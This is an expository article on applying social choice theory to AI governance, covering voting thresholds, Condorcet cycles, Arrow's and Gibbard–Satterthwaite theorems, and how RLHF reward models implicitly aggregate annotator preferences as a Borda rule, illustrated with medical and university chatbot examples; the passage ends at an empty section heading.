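# Mathematical frameworks for the democratic governance of AI systems

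## Which decisions about AI could be made by vote, and the terms needed to discuss them

Mathematical frameworks for the democratic governance of AI are proposals to make some decisions about AI systems by formal rules: voting rules, required majorities, vetoes, limits on what a majority may do, and procedures for changing the rules themselves. Most of them draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences or votes are combined into a collective decision. The theory dates to the eighteenth century, but its application to AI is recent and is motivated by concern about who makes the decisions now. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people typically make the important design choices, while the systems affect almost everyone.

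### Should a chatbot give medical advice?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bars its customers from using its models to build or offer tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved (*Usage policies*, 2026, version in force since 20 November). OpenAI wrote this rule and can grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions. None of the fourteen entries in the policy's changelog since February 2021 mentions a vote.

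Governments decide parts of the same question. Seven US states ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, has received hundreds of comments on how to approach generative AI in them, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). These comments are not votes, and the agency still makes the decision.

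Putting a decision about AI to a vote requires specifying the options, the voters, the form of the ballot, the rule for counting, and the status quo, meaning what stays in force if a proposal fails. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) came close to holding such a vote in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, and their figures show how much the result depends on each of these choices.

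The process began with an open online discussion among about 250 people of how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice. Software identified the statements that found agreement across demographic groups, and the language model GPT-4 turned those into draft clauses. The organisers then chose by hand which clauses to keep, and medical and policy experts and another 250 members of the public helped revise them. Much had therefore been decided before anyone voted on the final eleven-clause text.

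The voters were a sample of about 1,000 people chosen to represent the US population. The same procedure could have represented all of humanity instead, and might well have produced a different text. Voters stated their support for each clause separately and for the policy as a whole. Support was 75% for the whole policy and between 63% and 81% for individual clauses.

Konya and colleagues measured support but did not set a threshold for passing. All eleven clauses would pass if each needed more than half the votes, eight would pass at two thirds, and only five at three quarters. The complete policy, put to the same people as a single package, had 75% support, so it would just pass even at three quarters.

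The clause with the least support, at 63%, is the one closest to the original question. It would have the assistant answer general medical inquiries with a range of sourced information, but no diagnosis or treatment advice. Under a two-thirds requirement, the clause fails and the status quo remains. The chatbot may then go on diagnosing if no rule was in force before the vote, but not if the company had already banned diagnosis.

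### Which decisions, and who makes them now

Researchers have proposed formal rules for at least five kinds of decision about AI:

- Authorising a use. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected could vote on whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose at all, or on conditions that the finished system must meet.
- Choosing training data and objectives. Voters are unlikely to have views on single data points, but they may have views on how much of the data should come from which kind of source, or on how much accuracy to give up for a system that is easier to explain.
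- Writing an AI constitution, a set of principles that developers train or instruct a model to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere describe gathering such principles from the public and training a model on them.
- Releasing a model. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, treat this as separate from the question of how the model should behave, so that a company could give the public more say over one than over the other.
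- Governing an international project. If several states built advanced AI together, they would have to agree on how many votes each has and who can veto what.

At present the developer usually makes the first four of these decisions, within whatever the law allows. OpenAI, for example, asks for outside views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the document. It adopted some changes where the two disagreed, but OpenAI itself chose which ones. Anthropic's experiment had a similar limit. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used the publicly sourced principles in a research model and used one of them to train a model that it deployed.

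These exercises are consultations rather than votes. In a vote, the organisers decide in advance how the answers will determine the outcome, and they are bound by the result.

### Voting rules, profiles and majority cycles

Suppose there are n voters and a set of options. Each voter i has preferences Pᵢ, such as a ranking of the options from best to worst. The full list (P₁, …, Pₙ) is the preference profile. A voting rule, technically called a social choice function, is a function f that takes a profile and returns a decision, f(P₁, …, Pₙ).

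This definition does not require a voting rule to be fair. A function that always returns voter 1's favourite option qualifies, and social choice theorists call it dictatorial. They separate good rules from bad ones using axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule either satisfies or violates. One axiom, anonymity, requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Another, unanimity, requires the rule to select an option that every voter ranks first. The dictatorial rule satisfies unanimity but violates anonymity.

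The simplest rules for a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal use a voting threshold, the share of votes that the proposal needs to pass. With 1,000 voters, a simple majority is 501 votes, a two-thirds threshold is 667 and a three-quarters threshold is 750. Any threshold above one half is called a supermajority.

Majority voting can fail when there are three or more options. For example, a medical chatbot could follow one of three policies. Under Advise, the chatbot gives advice tailored to the user. Under Inform, it gives general information with sources and no diagnosis. Under Refer, it declines to answer and sends the user to a doctor. Three voters rank these policies as follows.

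| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Advise | Inform | Refer |
| Boris | Inform | Refer | Advise |
| Chen | Refer | Advise | Inform |

Chen's ranking is not unreasonable, though it may look odd. Chen would prefer that the AI leave medical questions to doctors. If it does answer, Chen thinks a partial answer is worse than a full one, because people will use the partial answer to diagnose themselves.

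When the group votes on the policies in pairs, Advise beats Inform by two votes to one (Ana and Chen). Inform beats Refer by two to one (Ana and Boris). Refer beats Advise by two to one (Boris and Chen). Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

A cycle lets whoever sets the agenda choose the result by changing the order of the votes, even if every ballot stays the same. If the chair puts Advise against Inform and then the winner against Refer, Refer wins. If the chair starts with Inform against Refer, Advise wins, and if the chair starts with Refer against Advise, Inform wins.

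A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes. If Chen swaps the lower two places, so that the ranking is Refer, Inform, Advise, then Inform beats Advise (Boris and Chen) and still beats Refer (Ana and Boris). Inform is now the Condorcet winner, even though only Boris ranks it first. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible profiles of strict rankings are cyclic, about 6%. Real electorates do not draw their rankings at random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often cycles occur.

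### Two kinds of threshold

"A medical chatbot needs 90%" could mean that 90% of voters must approve it, which is a voting threshold, or that it must answer 90% of test questions correctly, which is a performance threshold. A performance threshold is the level an AI system must reach on some measure before anyone may use it. A chatbot could meet either threshold without meeting the other.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should decide, period by period, whether it may keep running. Each person spends a governance currency for or against the agent. To calculate the support on each side, the formula takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. This gives many small contributions more weight than one large contribution with the same total. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute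 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The objector's raw total is larger, 36 to 20, but the formula gives (2+2+2+2+2)² = 100 in favour and 6² = 36 against, so net support is 64.

The agent may start only if supporters reach a minimum level, net support reaches a set margin, and the agent lies within limits that an outside evaluation has certified as safe. The required support works like a voting threshold, although it is not a share of votes. The certification is the performance side, and without it the agent stays off however much support it has. The status quo also matters, because Chandra and colleagues allow a lower margin for an agent that is already running. Suppose the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue, and a second objector contributes 4. Opposition rises to (6+2)² = 64 and net support drops to 36, which is enough for a running agent to continue but not for an identical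 one to start. Chandra and colleagues would not use this mechanism where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible.

The two thresholds are easy to confuse partly because people can vote on a performance threshold. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based procedures for such votes. Suppose five voters name the highest rate of dangerous errors they would accept from a medical chatbot: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 1%. If the most permissive voter exaggerates and says 50%, the median is still 1%, whereas the average rises from 2.7% to 10.7%. The vote sets the maximum error rate, but someone still has to test whether the chatbot stays within it. Bachmann and colleagues note that the answer may not be clear-cut and may need another collective decision.

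### Two kinds of constitution

The word "constitution" can also cause confusion. An AI constitution is addressed to a model and covers how it should behave, while a governing constitution is addressed to people and covers who decides, by what vote, within what limits, and how they may change those rules. For example, an AI constitution could include the sentence "Do not suggest to a user that they may be dying," and a governing constitution could require a two-thirds vote of a citizens' panel to remove it.

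The Model Spec is mainly an AI constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document with a process for modifying its parts, but OpenAI controls that process. The medical policy that Konya and colleagues produced opens with a clause, supported by 74%, that the policy should be expanded and updated regularly, but it does not assign anyone to do this or set the majority needed for a change. If a public writes an AI constitution but has no governing constitution, the company can change the text at any time.

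### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training a model on people's judgments of which of its answers is better. The developer shows annotators a prompt with two answers, asks them to pick one, and uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r that gives higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. In the usual version, the predicted share of people who prefer answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), so equal scores mean an even split and a gap of 0.85 means about 70 to 30. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around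 a shared truth. That is harmless where people mostly agree. But if 70% of annotators want the chatbot to suggest a diagnosis and 30% think it never should, there is no shared truth to recover, and fitting one score to each answer amounts to settling their dispute. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out more generally that many machine learning systems already combine people's preferences into collective decisions, often without anyone examining how.

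### What makes a framework mathematical

A proposal for governing AI is a mathematical framework if it states its inputs (who votes and what a ballot looks like) and the rule that turns them into a decision. People can then prove properties of the rule or measure how it behaves.

A second axiom, neutrality, requires a rule to treat all options alike: if everyone renames the options on their ballots, the winner's name changes in the same way. No rule that satisfies both anonymity and neutrality can always pick a single winner from the ballots alone, as the cycle above shows. Suppose a rule did pick a single winner there, and the voters then renamed Advise as Inform, Inform as Refer, and Refer as Advise. Ana's ballot would become the one Boris had, Boris's would become Chen's, and Chen's would become Ana's. The pile of ballots would be the same, so by anonymity the winner would be too. But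 the renaming changes every option's name, so by neutrality the winner would have to be different, which is a contradiction. Anyone who proposes a rule that satisfies both axioms therefore has to add a tie-breaker, such as a lottery, a chair's casting vote or the status quo.

Ana and Chen can both accept a list of principles that includes "AI should respect human autonomy" and still disagree about the chatbot, because the list contains no procedure for turning their two views into one policy.

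Ovadya and colleagues grade decision-making on a scale from L0, where the company decides alone, to L5, where democratic institutions also control when and how votes take place. The scale is more exact than a list of principles and is useful for comparing companies, but it does not specify how to count votes. Two companies on the same level could collect identical ballots from Ana, Boris and Chen, break the tie differently, and release chatbots that behave in opposite ways.

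## Treating an AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann and colleagues describe a deployed AI system as a function f. It takes an input X, such as a user's question, and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n stakeholders, and it returns an output Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

For any fixed X this is a voting rule. The stakeholders are the voters and the possible answers are the options.

Their running example is a chatbot that helps secondary school pupils find a university programme. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions. Parents' associations want the answers to include scholarships and admission requirements. Eight institutions each want the chatbot to give prominence to their own agenda. A pupil who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot replies with the country's top three computer science degrees. A bare list would satisfy at most three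 institutions and leave out the scholarships and admission requirements that the parents' associations asked for.

The company that builds the chatbot decides what f is, so it is not one of the voters. There are far too many possible answers for anyone to rank them all, so each stakeholder supplies something simpler, such as a sentence or a few comparisons. A tool such as a reward model then has to infer which of two answers that stakeholder would prefer.

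Some AI systems already combine people's preferences without anyone having chosen a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gave three language models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In 600 artificial cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating. For example, a noodle bar rated 10 and 3 has a higher total than a pizzeria rated 6 and 6 (13 to 12), but the pizzeria has the higher minimum (6 to 3). When the request named no rule, the three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) differed in how often their recommendations matched each rule, so the same two people could get different recommendations depending on which model they asked. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use.

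The models almost always declined to pick an option when users said they wanted to settle the trade-off themselves. When users did not say this, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the conflicting cases. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether people's stated preferences settle a decision.

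### Five axioms for a chatbot

Bachmann and colleagues adapt five axioms to this setting. Anonymity carries over directly, with stated preferences in place of ballots. A chatbot that ignores everyone's preferences satisfies it trivially, because f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) reduces to f(X) and swapping preferences has no effect. Equal treatment may also be the wrong aim when the system affects some stakeholders much more than others.

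Participation requires that stating a preference never leaves a stakeholder worse off than staying silent. Write Y₁ ⪰ᵢ Y₂ if stakeholder i finds Y₁ at least as good as Y₂. Then for every i:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ⪰ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ)

Stakeholder i takes part on the left side and stays away on the right. The formula in the paper has the two sides reversed, which would require staying away to always be at least as good as taking part, but the accompanying text makes the intended direction clear. Participation would be violated if a college asked the chatbot to mention its game design degree and the chatbot, which its developer trained to discount self-promotion, ranked the college lower than if it had sent nothing. Ordinary elections have the same problem. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, any rule that always elects the Condorcet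 winner when there is one will sometimes leave people worse off for voting. Satisfying participation does not guarantee stakeholders any influence, since a chatbot that ignores everyone and gives one fixed answer to each question also satisfies it.

The unanimity criterion does rule out such a chatbot, at least when the stakeholders agree on something. If all of them strictly prefer Y₁ to Y₂, and the system could have produced Y₁, it must not return Y₂. The majority criterion requires the same whenever more than half of them prefer Y₁ to Y₂. This is much stricter than the textbook version, which applies only when a majority ranks the same option first. In a Condorcet cycle, every answer loses to some other answer by a majority, so no system can satisfy the criterion there.

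Pareto efficiency rules out Y₂ if some available Y₁ is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. Suppose a line about scholarships would please the parents' associations and make no difference to the other nine stakeholders. Leaving it out violates Pareto efficiency but not unanimity. A Pareto-efficient answer can still be unfair. For example, an answer that advertises one college at everyone else's expense is Pareto-efficient if every alternative would be worse for that college.

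### Counting violations

Nobody can realistically prove that a chatbot satisfies these axioms for every question, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often it violates them. To measure participation, a tester removes one stakeholder at a time for each question, runs the system again and counts how often that stakeholder prefers the new answer. With 200 questions and ten stakeholders there are 2,000 comparisons, so 60 violations would be a rate of 3%.

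Randomness in a chatbot's answers can distort the measured violation rate. If a chatbot ignores its stakeholders and draws each answer at random, the runs with and without a given stakeholder are two draws from the same distribution. A stakeholder who is never indifferent between the two answers will prefer the one from the run without them half the time, so the measured violation rate is 50%. A chatbot that also ignores its stakeholders but always gives the same answer has a rate of 0%. Testers can correct for this by repeating each run many times and comparing averages, but that multiplies the computation required.

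Testing for unanimity, the majority criterion and Pareto efficiency requires finding a better answer that the system could have given. Sampling possible answers works badly if the better ones are rare. If one answer in 1,000 would be an improvement for everyone, a tester who samples 100 answers will miss it about 90% of the time. Bachmann and colleagues consider it more practical to compare the system's answer with the one it gives without any stakeholder input. If everyone prefers the answer without input, the consultation has made things worse. This check takes little effort, but it can't detect any other improvements.

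*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), by Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou, calculates how often a rule violates an axiom using only the profiles to which the axiom applies. By this measure, if stakeholders agree unanimously in 100 of 1,000 cases and the system overrides them in 50, its violation rate is 50%, not 5%. A low violation rate is also only limited evidence that a system satisfies an axiom. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025), by Abramowitz and Mattei, distinguishes between requiring a Pareto-optimal outcome and requiring a Pareto-efficient rule. Even a thousand Pareto-optimal outcomes would not prove that a rule is Pareto-efficient, because a single failure on another profile would disprove it.

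Researchers already measure violation rates for conventional voting rules. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) used simulated profiles of 50 voters each to compare established rules with neural networks trained to act as voting rules. A program can read voters' preferences directly from these simulated ballots, but someone testing a chatbot has to infer them, and errors in the inference will look like violations by the system. There are no standard benchmarks yet for measuring violation rates in chatbots.

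### Which voting problem fits which decision

Decisions made during development are often easier to put to a vote than the choice among all possible answers. Bachmann and colleagues match each of these decisions with a problem that social choice theorists have already studied.

| Decision | What people state | Matching voting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures a system must pass before use | The measures that matter to them | Multi-winner voting: choosing a small set from a longer list |
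| How strict each limit should be | A number | Median-based rules |
| Which data to train on | The mix they want, and types to exclude | Portioning: dividing a fixed total among types |
| How to label an example | The label they think fits | Epistemic voting where a correct label exists, otherwise a rule that returns several labels or a distribution |
| Which model architecture and training settings to use | Requirements, such as low energy use | Single-winner voting, or vetoes on unacceptable options |
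| How to fine-tune the model | Comparisons of answers, or values | Combining comparisons, or multi-winner voting on the values |
| How to adjust the released system | A mix of information sources, and principles | Portioning and multi-winner voting, done in advance because a vote on every query would be too slow |

Epistemic voting treats votes as evidence about a fact. If three annotators independently label a picture correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. There may be no correct label for whether a joke is offensive, and in that case the majority merely overrules the minority.

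A veto rule for architectures could let each group rule out a share of the options in proportion to its size. Under one such rule, a group with 35% of the votes could exclude three of ten candidates. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical requirements when choosing an architecture and ignore public opinion altogether. They also know of no method for choosing the measures and their limits in a single vote.

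### Five groups vote on an error rate

Suppose five groups vote on the maximum share of the university chatbot's answers that may contain factual errors. A stricter limit would delay the release, so no group wants zero. The parents' associations favour 1%, the education authorities 2%, the pupils 3%, the large universities 6% and the small colleges 8%. The mean is 4% and the median is 3%.

If the mean decides, the large universities can get exactly what they want by claiming to favour 16%, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 16 + 8)/5 = 6. The other groups can also misreport what they favour. Once everyone does, the only stable result is that the small colleges write 40%, the other four groups write 0%, and the mean is 8%. Averaging therefore gives the decision to the most permissive group, because the scale leaves much more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards.

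If the limit is the median, the large universities gain nothing by writing 16%, or even 100%, because they are already above the median and it stays at 3%. They can only move it by writing a number below 3%, which would push the limit further from the 6% they want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the parents' associations and the authorities, and the pupils already get the limit they want.

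The argument assumes that each group's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the group has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin showed in 1980 that, for such preferences, the median is one of a family of rules under which no group gains by exaggerating. Another rule in the family picks the second-lowest number, here 2%, which would suit people who prefer to be cautious.

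Neither rule determines who counts as a group. If the small colleges get three votes instead of one, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and the median doubles to 6% even though no one has exaggerated.

### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A single number is an unusually easy thing to vote on. Two famous theorems show that no voting rule can have every property one might want once there are three or more options and people may rank them in any way. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. A reward model also ranks options, by score. The theorem's premises are:

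1. There are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two.
2. The rule returns a result for every possible profile of rankings (universal domain).
3. The collective ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive: if A is at least as high as B and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
4. If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B (the Pareto condition).
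5. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that only dictatorships satisfy all five. One voter's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Independence is the premise that most practical rules violate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots: four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C gets 25, B gets 24 and A gets 20. If the four ABC voters lower their opinion of A and vote BAC instead, B rises to 28 and overtakes C, although no voter has changed how they rank B against C.

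Many non-dictatorial rules become available if we give up independence, but they produce different rankings. On the original ballots, the Borda count gives CBA. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, gives ABC. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by dropping its narrowest majority, gives BCA.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published their theorem separately in 1973 and 1975. It concerns honesty, and its premises are:

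1. The rule returns exactly one winner and uses no randomness.
2. At least three options can win, each under some profile.
3. Voters may hold any ranking of the options.
4. No voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking (strategyproofness).

Again, only dictatorships qualify. In the example with 23 ballots, if a voter whose true ranking is BCA submits BAC instead, C loses a point and ties with B on 24. If ties go to B, the voter's first choice wins because of the false ballot.

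The theorem does not show how often voters can gain by lying, or how much. For rules learned from data, researchers estimate a voter's regret, the most that the voter could gain by misreporting. An and Du warn that these estimates can be too low. A program has to search for the lie that helps the voter most, and if it misses that lie, the rule can seem harder to manipulate than it is.

### Mishra's argument

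Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that impossibility theorems rule out aligning an AI system with everyone by democratic means. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training a model by RLHF while treating all annotators equally. Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights leads Mishra to conclude that such a model will always violate some users' private ethical preferences. Mishra therefore recommends that developers disclose their voting rules, for example in model cards, and build systems for specific groups of users.

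In Mishra's example, annotators rank three possible behaviours: 30% rank them 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, selects behaviour 2. A runoff eliminates behaviour 3 and then selects behaviour 1 with 55% of the vote (Mishra's text mistakenly swaps the two results). The rankings also form a Condorcet cycle: 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

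This is a good argument for disclosure, and Du's results strengthen it. It is a weaker argument for impossibility, because several rules can be defensible even if they disagree. Arrow's theorem implies a dictator only if a rule meets all of his premises. Standard RLHF does not, since under idealised conditions it ranks answers as the Borda rule does. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions also omits universal domain, a premise that a designer might reasonably relax. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) calls it naive to infer from Arrow that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, and argues that the desirable axioms depend on the decision.

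### Ways around the theorems

Neither theorem applies to the vote on error rates, because the preferences are single-peaked. The 3% limit is the Condorcet winner, since the pupils, the large universities and the small colleges form a majority for it over any stricter limit, and the pupils, the authorities and the parents' associations form a majority for it over any looser one. No group gains by lying about its preferences. However, few questions about a chatbot's behaviour have answers that can be ordered along a single line like this.

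Researchers often make the looser assumption that preferences are linear. Each answer has numerical features, such as length or politeness, and each person scores an answer by a weighted sum of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption allows more strategyproof rules than the general case does. One type of rule holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating a preference has no effect.

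Under the same assumption, ordinary training can still produce a reward model that scores one answer above another even though every voter prefers the other. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study this problem in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It can happen because large differences on which voters disagree dominate the training, while a small difference on which they all agree has little influence. A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem, which they prove can persist for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks. They restore Pareto efficiency in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and are equally large, which suggests choosing training comparisons more carefully. However, Halpern and colleagues note that a chatbot can violate an axiom even when the reward model used to train it satisfies that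 axiom.

**Preference intensities.** Arrow's theorem assumes that voters submit only rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) stresses how much the theorem depends on this assumption, since non-dictatorial rules become possible with information about how strongly people feel, on a scale that allows comparisons between them. The simplest such rule adds up everyone's ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, discusses the usual justification for adding, a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi under which collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Someone still has to choose the weights and decide whether one person's rating of 10 means as much as another's.

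Adding up ratings also rewards exaggeration. The user who gave the noodle bar 3 and the pizzeria 6 can change the 3 to 0, and the pizzeria then wins by 12 to 10. Gibbard's theorem covers ballots of any kind, including ratings, so intensities help with Arrow's theorem but not with Gibbard's.

**Lotteries.** Language models already generate answers partly at random, so a voting rule for them could return probabilities. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on controversial questions this may be fairer than giving the same answer every time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other option or lottery beats by expected majority margin. In Mishra's example, behaviour 1 beats 2 by 10 points, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40. The maximal lottery picks behaviours 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities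 of 50%, 40% and 10%. Against behaviour 1, it has a 40% chance of losing by 10 points and a 10% chance of winning by 40, so its expected margin is zero. Its expected margin against each of the other two is also zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that this is the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's key conditions adapted to lotteries.

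Lotteries do less to stop voters from misreporting their preferences. Gibbard showed in 1977 that when preferences are unrestricted, the only strategyproof and unanimous lotteries are random dictatorships, which draw one voter at random and choose what that person wants. In Mishra's example, this gives probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. Random dictatorship is fairer than it sounds, since everyone can have the same chance of being drawn, but it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If most people slightly prefer an answer that badly harms a few, the lottery will usually choose that answer.

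Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare, compared with the best possible outcome, can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited in the four datasets they tested, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset ended up worse off than if the system had chosen between answers by coin toss. Lotteries also make less sense for a one-off decision, such as whether to release a model, because no later draws can even out the results.

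Dai and Fleisig think manipulation is a less pressing concern for reward models than for elections, because there are so many possible answers and the model gives each one a score. They cite research on simple classifiers in which about 10% of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. This finding is less reassuring when only one or two annotators judge a given comparison.

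**Narrower groups of users.** Mishra's solution works well for preferences that a system can accommodate one user at a time. One pupil can get long answers and another short ones without a vote. Dai and Fleisig distinguish such preferences from judgments that have to apply to everyone. Narrowing the group does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, since three people and three options are enough for a cycle. It helps if the members mostly agree, but such a group may exclude people the system affects. For example, a version of the university chatbot built for parents' associations could easily satisfy them, but the eight institutions would have no say over answers that influence how many pupils apply to them.

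## The voting rule hidden in training from human feedback

Training a chatbot by RLHF is a kind of election. Developers rarely choose a voting rule for it on purpose, but the formula that fits the reward model already contains one.

### Why reward models rank answers by Borda score

The formula is the one from the first section, the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of annotators prefer y to z, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

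When annotators have different preferences, the fitted scores may not match what any one of them thinks. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe these scores as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user.

With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores, ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the answers it might be compared with. If all pairs are compared equally often, this gives the same order as awarding points for each answer's place on the annotators' ballots.

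Halpern and colleagues, whose June 2026 survey traces the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where P(y ≻ z) is the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z. The right side is y's Borda score. The left side is the average share that the model predicts for y, and it increases with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

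For example, suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the developer compares the three answers equally often, A's Borda score is 0.51. B's is (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745, because everyone prefers B to C, and C's is (0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245. The reward model therefore ranks B first.

Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be set to 0. Solving the equation then gives about 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

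| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the predictions for each answer have the correct average. For A, the predictions of 33% and 69% average to 51%. No scores could match all three rows, because matching the first two would require equal scores for B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

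One argument for choosing B is that nobody ranks it last, while 49% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics fault it for favouring bland answers over distinctive ones.

The outcome can also depend on how the developer prepares the data. Many developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. On the same ballots, A now comes first.

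The next stage of training can magnify the result. In the idealised case, the chatbot's new probability of giving answer y is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r(y)), where a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model means a larger k. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B's probability is 58% at k = 1. At k = 5 it is 97%, so the chatbot almost never gives the answer that 51% of annotators ranked first.

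### Near-duplicate answers

In this example, everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier wording of B. Without C, A wins by 51% to 49%, but adding C makes B win.

Social choice theorists call near-identical options clones, and have long known that adding them can change which option wins under the Borda rule. Chatbot training is especially prone to this problem because developers sample the candidate answers from a language model, which may phrase one answer in ten ways and another in only one.

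Adding clones of a behaviour can change the winner even when annotators think the clones are as good as the original. In Mishra's example from the previous section, 55% of annotators prefer behaviour 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Behaviour 2 wins with a Borda score of 0.6, against 0.475 for behaviour 3 and 0.425 for behaviour 1. If two rewordings of behaviour 1 are added, with annotators evenly split between its three versions and their other preferences unchanged, behaviour 3 wins instead. Three of its four comparisons are now with versions of behaviour 1, and 70% of annotators prefer behaviour 3 in each of them. Its score rises to 0.5875, while behaviour 2's falls to 0.525.

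Halpern and colleagues present a definition and a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that when an answer is added within ε of an existing one, the two get scores within δ of each other and no existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

Standard Bradley–Terry fitting violates this condition. A weighted version satisfies it if small changes to an answer cause only small changes in how many people prefer it. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The three versions of behaviour 1 would together have roughly the weight that one version had before.

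Someone still has to decide which answers count as close. A measure based on wording could treat "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor some day" as nearly identical.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

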